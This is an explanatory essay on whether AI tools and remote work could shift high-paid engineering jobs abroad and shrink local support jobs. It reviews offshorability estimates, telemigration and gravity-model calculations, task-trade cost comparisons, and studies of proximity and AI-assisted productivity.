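# Whether AI and offshoring could move high-productivity knowledge work abroad and reduce demand for local support jobs

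## The claim, its terms and its steps

Offshoring is having work done in another country, either by a firm's own staff there or by a supplier. Public debate about it long focused on factories, and then on call centres. A newer claim concerns some of the best-paid office work. Firms have learned from remote work how to run teams whose members rarely meet, and AI tools can now write code, help people work across languages and explain an unfamiliar system to a newcomer. The claim is that firms can and will use both to have their most valuable engineering done in cheaper countries, and that the places that lose the engineers will also lose some of the jobs that existed because the engineers were there.

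A hypothetical software company has 400 engineers in Seattle and eight technicians on its help desk. One contractor supplies cleaners and guards, another runs the canteen, and some of the engineers buy lunch at the cafés across the street. The engineers also pay for childminders and haircuts, and the taxes on their homes and purchases help pay bus drivers and teachers. If the company hires its next 200 engineers in Bangalore and lets the Seattle team shrink as people quit, the cafés sell fewer lunches, even though none of their own jobs have moved abroad.

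### Offshoring and its neighbours

There is no agreed definition of offshoring. *International Trade* (2004), a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the word was used for several kinds of trade and investment, and that many definitions included the loss of jobs at home. Those definitions assume an answer to the question of whether offshoring destroys jobs at home. The plainer definition, work done in another country, leaves that question open.

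Outsourcing is having another firm do the work, at home or abroad. A bank that hires an Indian supplier to write its software is both outsourcing and offshoring. If it opens its own office in India instead, it is offshoring without outsourcing, and if it hires a payroll bureau in the next town, it is outsourcing without offshoring. Bank of America has used both forms of offshoring. According to the *World Investment Report 2004* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the bank bought software development from the Indian companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services before it announced a wholly owned back-office unit in Hyderabad, with at least 1,000 staff planned by mid-2005.

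An office of that second kind is called a capability centre, or "global capability centre" (GCC) in the industry, if it handles engineering, research or business functions for the whole company. According to *做空印度的不是AI，是数字时代的能力斩杀面* (2026), by the Chinese commentary account 万有逻辑, the multinational rents the building, issues its own badges and hires to its own standards, with no supplier in between. The article also cites a count by the Indian software association NASSCOM and the consultancy Zinnov of more than 2,100 centres in India, with about 2.36 million staff. India's chief economic adviser, Anantha Nageswaran, estimates that India has roughly half of all such centres in the world, according to Business Today's *India's GCCs moved from cost to capability* (2026). Capability centres matter more to the claim than suppliers do, because multinationals put research, product and AI teams in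 them, while the classic supplier contract covers standardised work sold by the hour.

Telemigration is the trade economist Richard Baldwin's term for "working from home when home is abroad", as he and Dingel define it in *Telemigration and Development*. A freelance designer in Manila who works for an agency in Chicago is a telemigrant. The agency hires abroad because pay is lower there, and the gap can be very large. Baldwin wrote in The Financial Express that a professor of economics in Zurich earns about 20 times what one in Manila earns. The term can also cover the staff of a capability centre, but its distinctive case is the individual who works outside any company office. Such people are hard to count. According to GAO, US firms in 2004 had to itemise their yearly purchases from unaffiliated foreigners only if they spent more than $1 million on one kind of service.

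If an engineer moves from San Francisco to Boise and keeps the same job, the job has not been offshored. A barista in San Francisco loses a customer, just as if the job had gone to Bangalore, but a barista in Boise gains one.

Knowledge work produces information or decisions. Much of it, such as routine payroll processing, is not high-productivity. High-productivity knowledge work has high value added per worker, meaning that the firm's sales exceed the cost of the goods and services it buys in by a large amount per worker. Outsiders can seldom see one person's value added, so they use pay as a rough guide. Software and hardware engineering is the main case.

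A job is offshorable if someone abroad could do it, whether or not anyone abroad ever does. Being able to do a job from home is not enough to make it offshorable. As Baldwin and Dingel point out, an office worker who took a laptop home in 2020 showed only that the work could be done outside the office. Moving the job abroad also requires a foreign worker with the skills, language and understanding of context that it demands.

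### Four fates of a job

An employer can move a job from Seattle to Bangalore. It can also automate the work, for example by using an AI agent (a program that carries out a whole task with little supervision) to fix the bugs that a junior engineer used to fix. Or it may never create the job in the first place. A job that stays in Seattle can also change. IZA World of Labor's *Offshoring and the migration of jobs*, a review of the research, reports that offshoring tends to push workers at home towards tasks that need more communication and judgement.

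These outcomes overlap somewhat, because a job that is never created also has a cause, which may be a hire abroad, software or weak sales. It still deserves its own heading because nobody is dismissed and no existing position is cut, so the loss leaves no trace.

Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,414 multinational firms as they adopted GitHub Copilot, a tool that helps people write software. Among firms that adopted it because a routine contract review happened to come up, technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to about 39. Departures did not rise. Total technical headcount did not detectably change in the first year, so headcount data alone would not have shown the tool's effect on hiring.

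Employment statistics can miss the effects of offshoring in the same way. GAO gives the example of an American company that opens an affiliate overseas and keeps its existing operations at home. The statistics show no change, and they cannot count the jobs the company might have created had it expanded at home. This is a reason to be careful with one reassuring figure from the same survey. Employers attributed 13,000 of the 1.5 million layoffs in the government's 2003 count of mass layoffs, or 0.9%, to overseas relocation. The count covered only establishments with at least 50 employees and layoffs of at least 50 people within five weeks, and it could not include jobs that were never created.

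Counting staff abroad as well helps only partly, because different causes can produce the same totals. Suppose the Seattle company goes from 400 engineers at home to 360, and from 100 in Bangalore to 140. Forty jobs may have moved, or AI agents may have taken over the work of forty people in Seattle while the Bangalore office grew to serve new customers in Asia. Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), an analysis of online professional profiles, notes that American multinationals grow abroad both to replace workers at home and to serve foreign customers, and that growth to serve foreign customers can add to demand for staff at home.

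Companies' own explanations for layoffs are limited evidence of the cause, because a firm that is both automating and offshoring can cite whichever reason investors prefer. Revelio Labs opens with Salesforce, which had just announced a large layoff in the San Francisco Bay Area after five years of shifting its workforce towards other countries. Eighteen months later, The Irish Times (2026) listed Salesforce among the companies that had cited AI, at least in part, for job cuts in the past year. It also reported that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas had linked more than 180,000 corporate job losses to AI since May 2023, 112,000 of them in 2026. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, suspects that some layoffs attributed to AI are really meant to free up cash for AI investment or to undo growth from the pandemic years.

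The effects of remote work and AI are also hard to separate statistically, because both tend to affect the same workers. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranks occupations by how well they suit remote work and by how exposed they are to generative AI, and finds a correlation of 0.77 between the rankings. Software developers are near the top of both. In the paper's data on 243 million new hires, each kind of exposure, analyzed alone, predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the share of hires going to juniors. When both are analyzed together, the remote-work effect remains and the AI effect mostly disappears. The paper's proposed explanation is that juniors are harder to supervise and slower to learn at a distance, so the result does not show that jobs went abroad. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds a similar overlap across sectors, where differences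 in remote work account for 43% of the variation in generative AI adoption.

Headcount data are not enough to tell these outcomes apart, because they do not show who does the work now or what the firm would have done otherwise.

### The jobs around the engineers

A support job is a local job that exists partly because high-productivity workers are nearby. Support jobs fall into four groups, which depend on those workers in different ways.

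The support jobs most closely tied to knowledge workers are inside the firm, such as help-desk staff, recruiters and office managers. Their number rises and falls with the number of people they support. Some of these jobs can also move abroad themselves. The economist Alan Blinder's ranking of American occupations, which Baldwin and Dingel reproduce, places computer support specialists in the two most offshorable categories, alongside programmers. A help-desk technician may therefore lose the job even if the engineers' jobs stay.

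The next group is contracted building and office services: cleaning, security, catering and repairs. IZA World of Labor lists office cleaning and cooking among the tasks that are impossible to offshore, because they must be done on site. These jobs depend more on how much office space is in use than on how many people a company employs. A company that keeps all its engineers but lets them all work from home also needs fewer cleaners.

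A third group is the consumer services that engineers pay for, such as cafés, restaurants, childcare, gyms and hairdressers. Demand for them depends on how much engineers earn and where they spend it. An engineer who loses one job and finds another across town at similar pay is still a customer, even though the old employer's help desk has one person fewer to serve.

Jobs in public services funded by local taxes are the least directly affected when a firm moves work abroad. The loss reaches teachers, bus drivers and park staff through the city budget, probably years later and mixed with the effects of everything else that changes tax revenue.

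Economists call the engineer's job tradable, because it can serve customers anywhere, and the barista's non-tradable, because it serves people nearby. Baldwin remarked in an interview with the World Economic Forum (2019) that a huge number of people work in London's offices, restaurants and bars, and that service workers there had never faced international competition. The claim about support jobs requires only that these workers' customers face such competition. The local multiplier, the number of additional local jobs that come with one additional tradable job, measures how much support jobs depend on those customers. The second half of the argument depends on the multiplier's size.

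### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the argument needs the following.

1. People abroad can do much high-value knowledge work.
2. AI lowers the cost of having it done abroad by more than it lowers the cost of doing it at home or by machine.
3. Firms do in fact move it.
4. Local support jobs depend on the workers who leave.
5. Nothing at home makes up for the loss.

Premise 2, the only one that mentions AI, compares the costs of having a task done abroad, by the engineer in Seattle, and by AI alone. AI might well reduce offshoring friction, the extra labour that distance, language, time zones and missing context add to a task done abroad. But AI also makes the engineer in Seattle faster, and it may do the task with no engineer at all. Raymond and Dillon write that coding tools could help remote developers work across time zones and in a company's private systems, or could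 replace offshore teams first if those teams mostly get well-defined implementation work. The Economist's *India’s IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the software development and payroll processing that firms send to India among the tasks AI is best placed to take over. So premise 2 could be false even if AI is extremely capable. Without premise 2, the argument is only about telework and wages, and anyone could have made it before generative AI existed.

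Premise 5 can be read as a claim about one place or about the whole country, and the two readings support different conclusions. The weaker conclusion, that some places lose support jobs, requires premise 5 to hold only locally, as when engineering jobs leave one city and nothing comparable replaces them there. The stronger conclusion is that the country as a whole has fewer support jobs. That requires every offset in the national economy to fall short, including the new customers of the barista in Boise.

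Lower costs could create jobs that offset those lost to offshoring. IZA World of Labor gives the example of a British bank that moves 500 back-office posts to India. Newspapers would report 500 lost jobs, but the total loss would be larger because the bank's suppliers at home would also lose some work. However, lower costs may allow the bank to expand in Britain. Its business customers may pay less and expand too, and households that save on banking would spend the money on something else. Economists call the direct loss the displacement effect and the gains from lower costs the productivity effect. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer for Britain as a whole is a poor guide to what happens near the bank's former office. Evidence for the weak conclusion is therefore poor evidence for the strong one, though people often present the two together in public debate.

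### Who believes it

Several academics take seriously the risk that knowledge work could move abroad. Baldwin advised anyone able to work from home to "be very scared", as quoted by Thier (2022) in *Remote work could be the reason you don’t have a job*. Anna Stansbury, who teaches on the future of work at MIT, told Thier that the change would be seismic if well-paid office jobs suddenly went to poorer countries. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom estimated that around 15% of American jobs in work such as software development and customer service could move overseas within the decade, Fortune (2023) reported. Council on Economic Policies' *Double Whammy* combines the fear of offshoring with the fear of automation, using the example of a German engineering job done remotely from India. It adds a condition that the warnings tend to omit, which is that imported services and AI would have to replace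 local professionals faster than new jobs appear. All of these warnings concern the knowledge workers themselves, and the effect on local support workers such as cleaners gets much less attention.

Doubters can point to earlier warnings that have mostly not come true. Blinder was already warning about offshoring in 2007, but an article in Social Europe observes that the feared changes had not yet arrived on the scale predicted. IZA World of Labor finds that offshoring has a small net effect on employment at home, though some less skilled workers lose out.

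Baldwin belongs on both lists. In their chapter, he and Dingel conclude that telemigration starts from too low a base to threaten service workers in rich countries much, "unless something radical changes". They base this on a standard trade model in which a modest fall in the cost of trading services produces a modest rise in trade. They also describe conditions under which a small fall could have large and lopsided effects. Thier dates the paper to October 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT.

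## Which knowledge work can be done abroad, and what keeps it at home

Economists have tested the first premise, that people abroad can do much high-value knowledge work, mostly by going through lists of occupations and judging each one. The best-known attempt is by Blinder (2007), in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*. He gave each of 817 American occupations an offshorability score from 0 to 100, chose a cut-off, and added up the people who worked in the occupations above it in 2004:

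offshorable jobs = Σ oᵢ × Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the number of workers in occupation i, and oᵢ is 1 if the occupation scores above the cut-off and 0 otherwise.

To set the scores, Blinder and a research assistant read the job descriptions in O*NET, an online database of American occupations. They first asked whether workers have to be at a particular place in the United States. Dentists and farm workers do, so they scored 25 or less. If workers could be elsewhere, the next question was whether they have to be near the rest of their work unit. Computer programmers don't, and they scored 100. For workers who do need to be near their unit, they asked whether the whole unit could leave the country. A factory can, so factory workers scored between 51 and 75, while shipping clerks scored between 26 and 50.

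Software engineers scored 74, which under the scheme implies that they need to work alongside their colleagues but do not need to be in the United States. A company that wants their work done abroad therefore has to build a team there, which is the purpose of a capability centre.

Blinder's estimate of how many American jobs could move abroad depends on the cut-off score. Counting only jobs that score above 50 gives 22.2%, or 28.9 million. Lowering the cut-off to 37 gives 25.6%, and lowering it to 26 gives 29.0%, or 37.8 million. His own best guess was 26 to 29%. These jobs could leave within a decade or two, assuming steady progress in communications technology, but he declined to estimate how many would. The scores only rank jobs, so a programmer's score of 100 does not mean that the job is certain to go.

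Highly paid jobs were about as offshorable as low-paid ones. The rank correlation of offshorability with pay was 0.01, and with education it was 0.08. PRB's reprint of Blinder's ten highest-ranked occupations lists 2007 annual pay of $26,350 for data entry keyers and $95,420 for actuaries.

Blinder's estimates rested on his own judgement, so he hired a human resources professional to score the same occupations independently. The two agreed on whether an occupation could move abroad at all in 587 of 799 cases (73%, although the paper's text gives roughly 80%). Among the 202 occupations that both thought could move, their rankings had a correlation of only 0.38. A mechanical index that Blinder built from O*NET's ratings matched his rankings less well, with a correlation of 0.16, but it is a weak check because it put telemarketers among the hardest workers to replace from abroad.

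### Estimates from 11 to 38%

Other researchers, several of whom Blinder reviews, got quite different totals, largely because they counted different things. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated 11% of private service jobs worldwide, looking only about five years ahead. Bardhan and Kroll also got 11%, for the United States, by including only occupations in which firms had already begun to offshore or planned to. Van Welsum and Vickery got about 20%, based on how heavily each industry uses information technology.

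The highest figure, 38%, comes from a method based on where jobs are located instead of on job descriptions. *Measuring Tradable Services and the Task Content of Offshorable Services Jobs* (Jensen and Kletzer, 2010) explains the reasoning. Day-care workers are spread across the country roughly as families are, but insurers cluster in Hartford, so they must be selling to customers elsewhere. A service that people can sell across state lines might also sell abroad. Jensen and Kletzer therefore measured how geographically concentrated each occupation was, and classed it as tradable if the concentration passed a threshold.

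Using geographic concentration to identify jobs that can be done abroad misclassifies some occupations. Jensen and Kletzer concede that manicurists cluster in big cities and gaming supervisors in casino towns, though neither can work from abroad. Blinder objects that an index built this way rated judges 96% tradable and data entry keyers 7%. In a later survey, *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, Blinder and Krueger (2009) used workers' own reports and professional coders' assessments instead of geography or a single expert's opinion. Each of their measures classed about 25% of American jobs as offshorable.

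There is little disagreement about software, so the range from 11 to 38% mostly reflects disagreement about other occupations. Jensen and Kletzer classed 100% of employment in computer and mathematical occupations as tradable by the map method. When they judged the content of the jobs instead, 93.4% fell in the most tradable group.

Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that Americans could do 37% of jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, entirely from home. They ruled out occupations that require such things as daily outdoor work or operating machinery. People often quote this estimate alongside the figures above, but it measures whether current workers could do their jobs from home, while offshoring requires a capable replacement abroad. The estimate includes 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers, who were teaching online at the time. It excludes textile workers, who can't work from home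 but whose jobs have been moving abroad for decades. The 37% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of jobs that could leave.

### What became of the jobs at the top of the list

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's offshorability scores with census data on 414 occupations. He found no relationship between an occupation's score and its growth over the following decade, and the result held across several versions of the analysis.

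Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes the totals from a New York Times report on the study. Of the 26 "highly offshorable" occupations with data, 15 added jobs and 11 lost them. Together, the 26 had a net loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs over ten years. The next tier, which includes software engineers in Blinder's scheme, gained more than 1.5 million.

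Ozimek found that the share of people working at home did rise most in the occupations with the highest offshoring scores. Technology let these jobs leave the office, but many of them moved only to workers' homes. Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that has an interest in remote work looking harmless, but his job-growth comparison uses public data. His other evidence is weaker. American clients on Upwork hire more freelancers from the United States than from any other single country, but they could still be hiring most of their freelancers abroad.

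Blinder counted the jobs that could move abroad, not the jobs that would, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. He did make one guess, which has held up poorly. He suspected that the government's job projections for 2004 to 2014, which showed no correlation with his scores, were too optimistic for the offshorable occupations.

Like other employment statistics, Ozimek's data do not count jobs that firms never created at home, so they cannot show how many programmers America would have had without offshoring to India. The data also end before the pandemic.

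### From trade statistics to a count of telemigrants

Baldwin and Dingel start from the work that rich countries already buy abroad. When an American firm pays someone in India for office work, the payment counts as an import of services. If the whole payment is wages, which is a bold simplification that they admit to, then:

telemigrants = services imports ÷ foreign annual wage

In 2019 the United States imported about $11 billion of "other business services" from India. At an Indian wage of about $4,500 a year, that would pay 2.38 million telemigrants, meaning people in India who work remotely for American clients.

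To predict what easier remote work would add, they use the gravity equation, a standard tool in which trade between two countries rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. They estimate a distance elasticity of −0.707 for this category, so 1% less distance goes with about 0.7% more trade. They then suppose that distance shrinks by 25%, which would make Bangalore, about 14,000 kilometres from Palo Alto, roughly as close as Taipei. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.707 gives about 18% more trade, or 420,000 more jobs in India.

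The multiplication is a linear approximation that works best for small changes. The constant-elasticity formula gives 0.75^(−0.707) ≈ 1.23, or 23% more trade and about 540,000 jobs. Baldwin and Dingel consider the thought experiment radical. In their data, the effect of distance hardly weakened between 2005 and 2019, and at that rate the weakening would take decades to change trade appreciably.

Baldwin and Dingel call the result modest, and it is small relative to India's labour force of about half a billion. It looks larger relative to the American workforce, which had only 389,090 computer programmers in 2004, according to Blinder's data. This trade also grows for reasons other than falling distance. India's exports of other business services to the world rose by 12% a year between 2005 and 2019, before adjusting for inflation, a rate that produces 18% growth in about a year and a half.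 Baldwin and Dingel note that such growth also reflects changes in supply, which would include more trained workers. Their experiment holds supply fixed, so it gives little indication of what happens as India trains more engineers.

The estimated number of jobs also depends heavily on the wage. American imports from Canada in the same category were also about $11 billion, but the formula gives 190,000 telemigrants for Canada and 2.38 million for India. Nearly all of that gap comes from the difference in pay. The Indian wage used is the average for urban men in technician and associate professional jobs, 28,923 rupees a month. An engineer hired by a multinational in Bangalore can expect to earn much more. Elsewhere in the paper, Baldwin and Dingel use $10,000 a year as an illustration. The table changes only the wage, keeping the imports and the 18% fixed. The $30,000 wage is hypothetical.

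| Assumed Indian wage per year | Telemigrants at the start | Added by a 25% cut in distance |
|---|---|---|
| About $4,500 | 2.38 million | 420,000 |
| $10,000 | 1.1 million | 190,000 |
| $30,000 | 360,000 | 63,000 |

A case from the United States suggests that the lowest wage, $4,500 a year, is too low an estimate for professional work. Thier (2023), in *Remote work could be why you lose your job*, describes an employee of the Society for Human Resource Management who asked to move from Virginia to North Carolina and work remotely. The chief executive instead outsourced the job to India and saved 40% in labour costs. Baldwin and Dingel put average American pay in computer and mathematical jobs at $41.51 an hour, or about $83,000 a year. Replacing a worker on that pay with one earning $4,500 would save about 95%. This is only one case, and the price presumably included the supplier's margin,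 but firms base their decisions on the price they pay rather than the average wage in a labour force survey.

A larger problem is that "other business services" leaves out computer services. The IMF's *C.6 Trade in Services Classifications* lists them under a separate heading, with telecommunications and information services. Other business services includes research and development, consulting and technical services. Eurostat's *Measuring international trade in services* shows that the previous edition of the rules also kept computer services separate, so they are left out whichever edition the data follow. The 2.38 million therefore excludes India's software exports, which most people have in mind when they worry about offshoring to India, except where the statistics record them as research or technical services.

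The low wage inflates the 2.38 million figure, while the omission of computer services reduces it. The figure is not the number of Indians who write code for Americans. Adding computer services would leave the predicted percentage unchanged unless their elasticity differed, but the same percentage of a larger base would mean more jobs.

### When a small saving moves a lot of work

Much of the gravity equation's result also follows from its assumption of a constant elasticity. Under that assumption, a fall in trade costs raises every country's exports by the same proportion, so trade that starts small stays small unless costs fall a lot. Baldwin and Dingel acknowledge this, and they build another model to find the conditions under which the public's fear would make sense.

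The model has a rich country, North, and a poor one, South. Northern workers are more productive in every service task, but they also cost more. A northern firm saves money by sending a task south if

North's productivity edge × offshoring friction < North's wage ÷ South's wage

Friction of 1.4 means that a task takes 40% more labour when someone does it across the border. Suppose that northern wages are four times southern wages and that northern workers are three times as productive in nearly every office task. With friction at 1.4, South needs 4.2 times as much labour as North to do these tasks, which outweighs its lower wages, so the work stays in North. If better tools reduce friction by 7%, to 1.3, South needs only 3.9 times as much labour, and nearly every office task becomes cheaper there.

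If North's productivity edge varied more, running evenly from one to nine across tasks, the same fall would raise the share of tasks that are cheaper in South only from about 23% to about 26%. The effect is larger in Baldwin and Dingel's model because they assume that most service tasks have nearly the same productivity gap. They call the resulting curve a hockey stick, with a long flat stretch for ordinary services and a short steep one for the sophisticated services in which North is far ahead.

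They expect that shape because know-how spreads. If an industry stops innovating, poorer countries gradually catch up on its most advanced tasks, and the differences between tasks shrink. Most services innovate slowly, so poorer countries have had time to catch up. In high-tech services, rich countries keep innovating, so the gap stays wide.

For the shift to be sudden, trade in goods must also be large enough to hold relative wages in place beforehand. Otherwise, southern wages would already have adjusted until South could sell some services. Once the work starts to move, northern wages fall relative to southern ones, which limits how much work moves.

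Baldwin and Dingel write that checking whether services look like this would take substantial empirical work, and they do not claim to have shown it. They do point to a pattern that fits. Rich countries provide about 75% of the world's service exports, but developing countries have the advantage in office and professional services sold through digital platforms, a small but fast-growing segment.

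The model gives more support to the fear that payroll and routine coding will move abroad than to the fear that a company's most valuable engineers will. The tasks that would move all at once are on the flat part of the curve. Baldwin and Dingel put engineering among the sophisticated services that rich countries export, which places it on the steep part, where a modest fall in friction changes little. That presumably describes the design of a new processor better than the upkeep of a twenty-year-old billing system, though both are engineering jobs.

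Press accounts have left out some of this caution. Thier writes that Baldwin and Dingel predict telemigrants will inevitably do the tasks that people in highly offshorable jobs can do remotely. Baldwin and Dingel wrote only that this seemed inevitable for some of the tasks that people can do remotely.

### Why firms have paid for engineers in expensive cities

Managers of software companies know that wages are lower abroad. Many of them still pay for engineers in San Francisco and Seattle, so they must think the benefits are worth the higher wages.

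Language and shared context are part of what keeps knowledge work at home. Baldwin and Dingel used O*NET's ratings of the skills each occupation needs, on a scale from 1 to 5, and found that jobs people can do remotely depend more on English, writing and persuasion than other jobs do. English scores as high as 4.96, for public relations specialists. Technical jobs vary widely in how much persuasion they need, with scores of 4.25 for sales engineers and 1.66 for mathematical technicians. An engineer who has to win over customers is therefore much harder to replace with someone in Hanoi than a technician who runs calculations.

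Time zones matter when people have to work at the same time. Bangalore is about half a day ahead of Seattle, so a question that a colleague at the next desk would answer in a minute may have to wait until the next morning. Each foreign office is also another place from which designs can leak, and the company may have to defend them under another legal system. Governments also restrict the export of some technology. In Baldwin and Dingel's regressions, time-zone differences, a shared language and a common legal origin are all significantly associated with how much countries trade in services.

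Engineers also learn from other engineers nearby, including those at other firms. Enrico Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used the decline of Kodak in Rochester, New York, to measure this. Digital photography ruined Kodak's main business, and the city's high-tech cluster shrank by about half. Between 1996 and 2007, the patent output of Rochester inventors who worked neither for Kodak nor in photography fell by about 20% relative to that of inventors in other cities, although they had the same skills as before. Other troubles in the city may explain some of the fall, but Moretti also found in American patent data more generally that inventors produced more after moving to larger clusters.

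Inside a firm, distance seems to hurt training most. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings a few blocks apart. Engineers who sat in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more online feedback than those with a teammate in the other building. Most of that advantage disappeared when the pandemic sent everyone home, which is good evidence that sitting together had caused it. Even one distant teammate reduced feedback among those who sat together, so a company that adds two people in Bangalore to a team of eight in Seattle may also reduce feedback among the eight. But the engineers who sat together also wrote less code, especially the senior ones, who were busy helping the juniors. A firm that spreads its team out may therefore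 get more done this year but have fewer good senior engineers later.

Remote work may also make it harder to come up with new ideas. In *Virtual Communication Curbs Creative Idea Generation* (2022), Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav randomly assigned about 1,500 engineers at a multinational telecoms company to think up product ideas in pairs, either in the same room or by video. The video pairs came up with fewer ideas but were no worse at choosing which one to pursue. The sessions were short and involved only two people, so the results are a better guide to brainstorming meetings than to a year of ordinary engineering.

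Some distributed work, however, goes well. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird et al., 2009) compared parts of Windows Vista that Microsoft's engineers wrote at one site with parts they wrote across several, and found a negligible difference in failures after release. Distance therefore need not produce bad software, though Microsoft had plenty of experience in dividing up large programs, and a firm trying it for the first time might do worse. *Work-from-Anywhere* (Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson, 2021) found that American patent examiners who already worked from home produced 4.4% more once their employer let them live where they liked. Examiners work mostly alone, and those in the study stayed in the United States, so it tests distance from the office without the language, legal and time-zone problems of offshoring.

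The studies of proximity also give only limited support for keeping work at home. They show the value of being near teammates and other engineers, but none shows that the team has to be in America. Engineers who share a room in Bangalore can review one another's code and train their juniors just as a team in Seattle can, and Bangalore has its own large cluster of engineers. A company loses much more by splitting a team across two continents than by putting the whole team abroad. A whole team abroad still lacks easy contact with headquarters and customers, but that matters less for a product the team can run by itself.

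## How AI changes the choice between home, abroad and machine

A company that considers putting a team in Bangalore has to weigh lower wages against the extra labour that distance demands. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Trading Tasks*, built a well-known trade model around this comparison. They treat production as a long series of tasks, and the firm chooses a location for each task separately. A task goes abroad when

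home wage > foreign wage × the task's offshoring friction

They write the friction as β × t(i), where β depends on the general state of transport and communications and applies to every task, and t(i) is specific to task i. The value of t(i) is low for routine work that someone can describe in written rules, and high for work that needs a person on the spot or relies on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words. When better communications lower β, the tasks with a low t(i) move abroad first. As in Blinder's rankings, these are not always low-skilled tasks. A radiologist needs years of training to read an X-ray but can do it from another continent.

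In this rule, friction means anything that makes the foreign team need more hours, including any shortfall in skill, which Baldwin and Dingel model separately.

AI adds a third way to get the task done, so the firm now compares three costs:

- at home: the home wage
- abroad: the foreign wage × friction
- by machine: the price of the AI agent, plus the pay of whoever supervises it

Premise 2 holds for a task if AI makes the second cost the lowest when it was not the lowest before.

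### An illustrative example

Suppose a year of an engineer's time, including pay, taxes and office space, costs $180,000 in Seattle and $60,000 in Bangalore. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The break-even friction is 180,000 ÷ 60,000 = 3, so the work moves only if the Bangalore team needs less than three times as much labour as the Seattle team.

| Case | Seattle | Bangalore | AI agent | Cheapest |
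|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, friction 3.5 | $180,000 | $210,000 | not available | Seattle |
| A tool cuts friction to 2.5 | $180,000 | $150,000 | not available | Bangalore |
| A tool makes both teams 25% more productive, friction 3.5 | $144,000 | $168,000 | not available | Seattle |
| An agent can do the work, friction 2.5 | $180,000 | $150,000 | $40,000 plus supervision | AI agent |

A tool that makes both teams equally more productive lowers both costs by the same proportion, so the cheaper location stays the same. An AI tool that makes all of a company's engineers 25% faster therefore gives it no new reason to hire in Bangalore. If anything, the tool slightly favours keeping the work at home. At a friction of 2.5, moving saves $30,000 without the tool and $24,000 with it, and the smaller saving may not cover the cost of opening an office.

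Unequal productivity gains do affect the choice. If a tool makes the Seattle team 20% more productive and the Bangalore team 40% more productive, Bangalore gains about 17% relative to Seattle. At a friction of 3.5, that is just enough for the move to break even, with the work costing $150,000 in both places.

The agent replaces the engineer in either city, because at $40,000 it costs less than a Bangalore engineer would even with no friction. The employer then only has to decide where to locate the supervisor. If supervision takes a fifth of an engineer's time, it costs $36,000 in Seattle and $12,000 times the friction in Bangalore. The break-even friction is still 3, but at a friction of 2.5, moving the supervisor's job abroad saves only $6,000, compared with $30,000 for the original job. Friction may also be higher for supervision than for the work itself, because the supervisor has to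 know what the customer wanted.

The rule applies to one firm and one task at a time. In a later paper, *Task Trade between Similar Countries* (2008), Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg assume that firms doing the same task in the same place make one another more productive. A firm that moves alone loses this benefit, while a firm that follows many others regains it abroad. Friction might therefore be 3.5 for the first American company to build a chip design team in Bangalore and 2.5 for the hundredth, without any change in technology. This makes it hard to attribute a wave of moves to AI just because the moves came after AI tools did.

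Employment at home also depends on the size of what Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call the productivity effect, so the rule alone does not determine it.

### What helps engineers abroad

Language is the most obvious barrier that AI lowers. An engineer in Hanoi who reads English well but writes it slowly can now use AI to write a clear design document for colleagues in Seattle, and software can transcribe and translate their meetings. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides some evidence of this. It studied customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from small American businesses, and found that an AI assistant that suggested replies made the agents' written English more fluent.

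This gain may not go to the countries that do most of the offshore work now. IMA India's *The invisible export* warns that India's advantage in English is weakening. If an AI tool lets a Vietnamese or Brazilian engineer write English as well as an Indian one, some work may move from Bangalore to Hanoi or São Paulo, with no effect on engineers in Seattle.

Lack of context is a larger obstacle for engineers abroad than language. An engineer new to a twenty-year-old billing system has to find out why the code rounds some invoices up, and the person who knows may be in Seattle, where it is the middle of the night. An AI tool with access to the whole codebase and its history can often explain the rule at once. The tool is less useful to the Seattle engineer who wrote the rule. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a pattern like this in a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers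 working on software they knew well. The AI tools of early 2025 made them 19% slower, and the slowdown was worse on the tasks they knew best. Tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is obsolete, but familiarity probably still reduces what an engineer gains from having the code explained. A codebase also leaves out a good deal of context, such as a promise that a salesperson made to a customer.

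Less experienced workers also seem to gain more from AI assistants. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) lists several findings to that effect, including the study of support agents, who solved about 15% more problems per hour on average and about 30% more if they were less experienced and less skilled. If offshore teams have more beginners, which is far from certain, assistants will narrow the gap between them and the teams at home. The finding is about experience, though people often use it as though it were about countries. Juniors in Seattle gain as much as juniors in Bangalore, and a capability centre that hires engineers with fifteen years' experience gets no special advantage.

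Low pay also gives offshore workers some protection from automation. In the example above, a routine task costs $72,000 in Bangalore at a friction of 1.2. An agent that costs $100,000 with supervision would replace a Seattle engineer doing that task, but not an engineer in Bangalore. The protection lasts only until the cost of a supervised agent falls below $72,000.

### What works against them

A firm that sends work to a supplier abroad usually has to describe it in enough detail that a stranger can do it and someone else can check the result. An AI agent needs much the same detail. A ticket that specifies which function is broken, what it should return and which tests it must pass can go to either an engineer in Bangalore or an agent. The tasks easiest to offshore are therefore often the easiest to automate, and AI can take them over before firms have finished moving them abroad.

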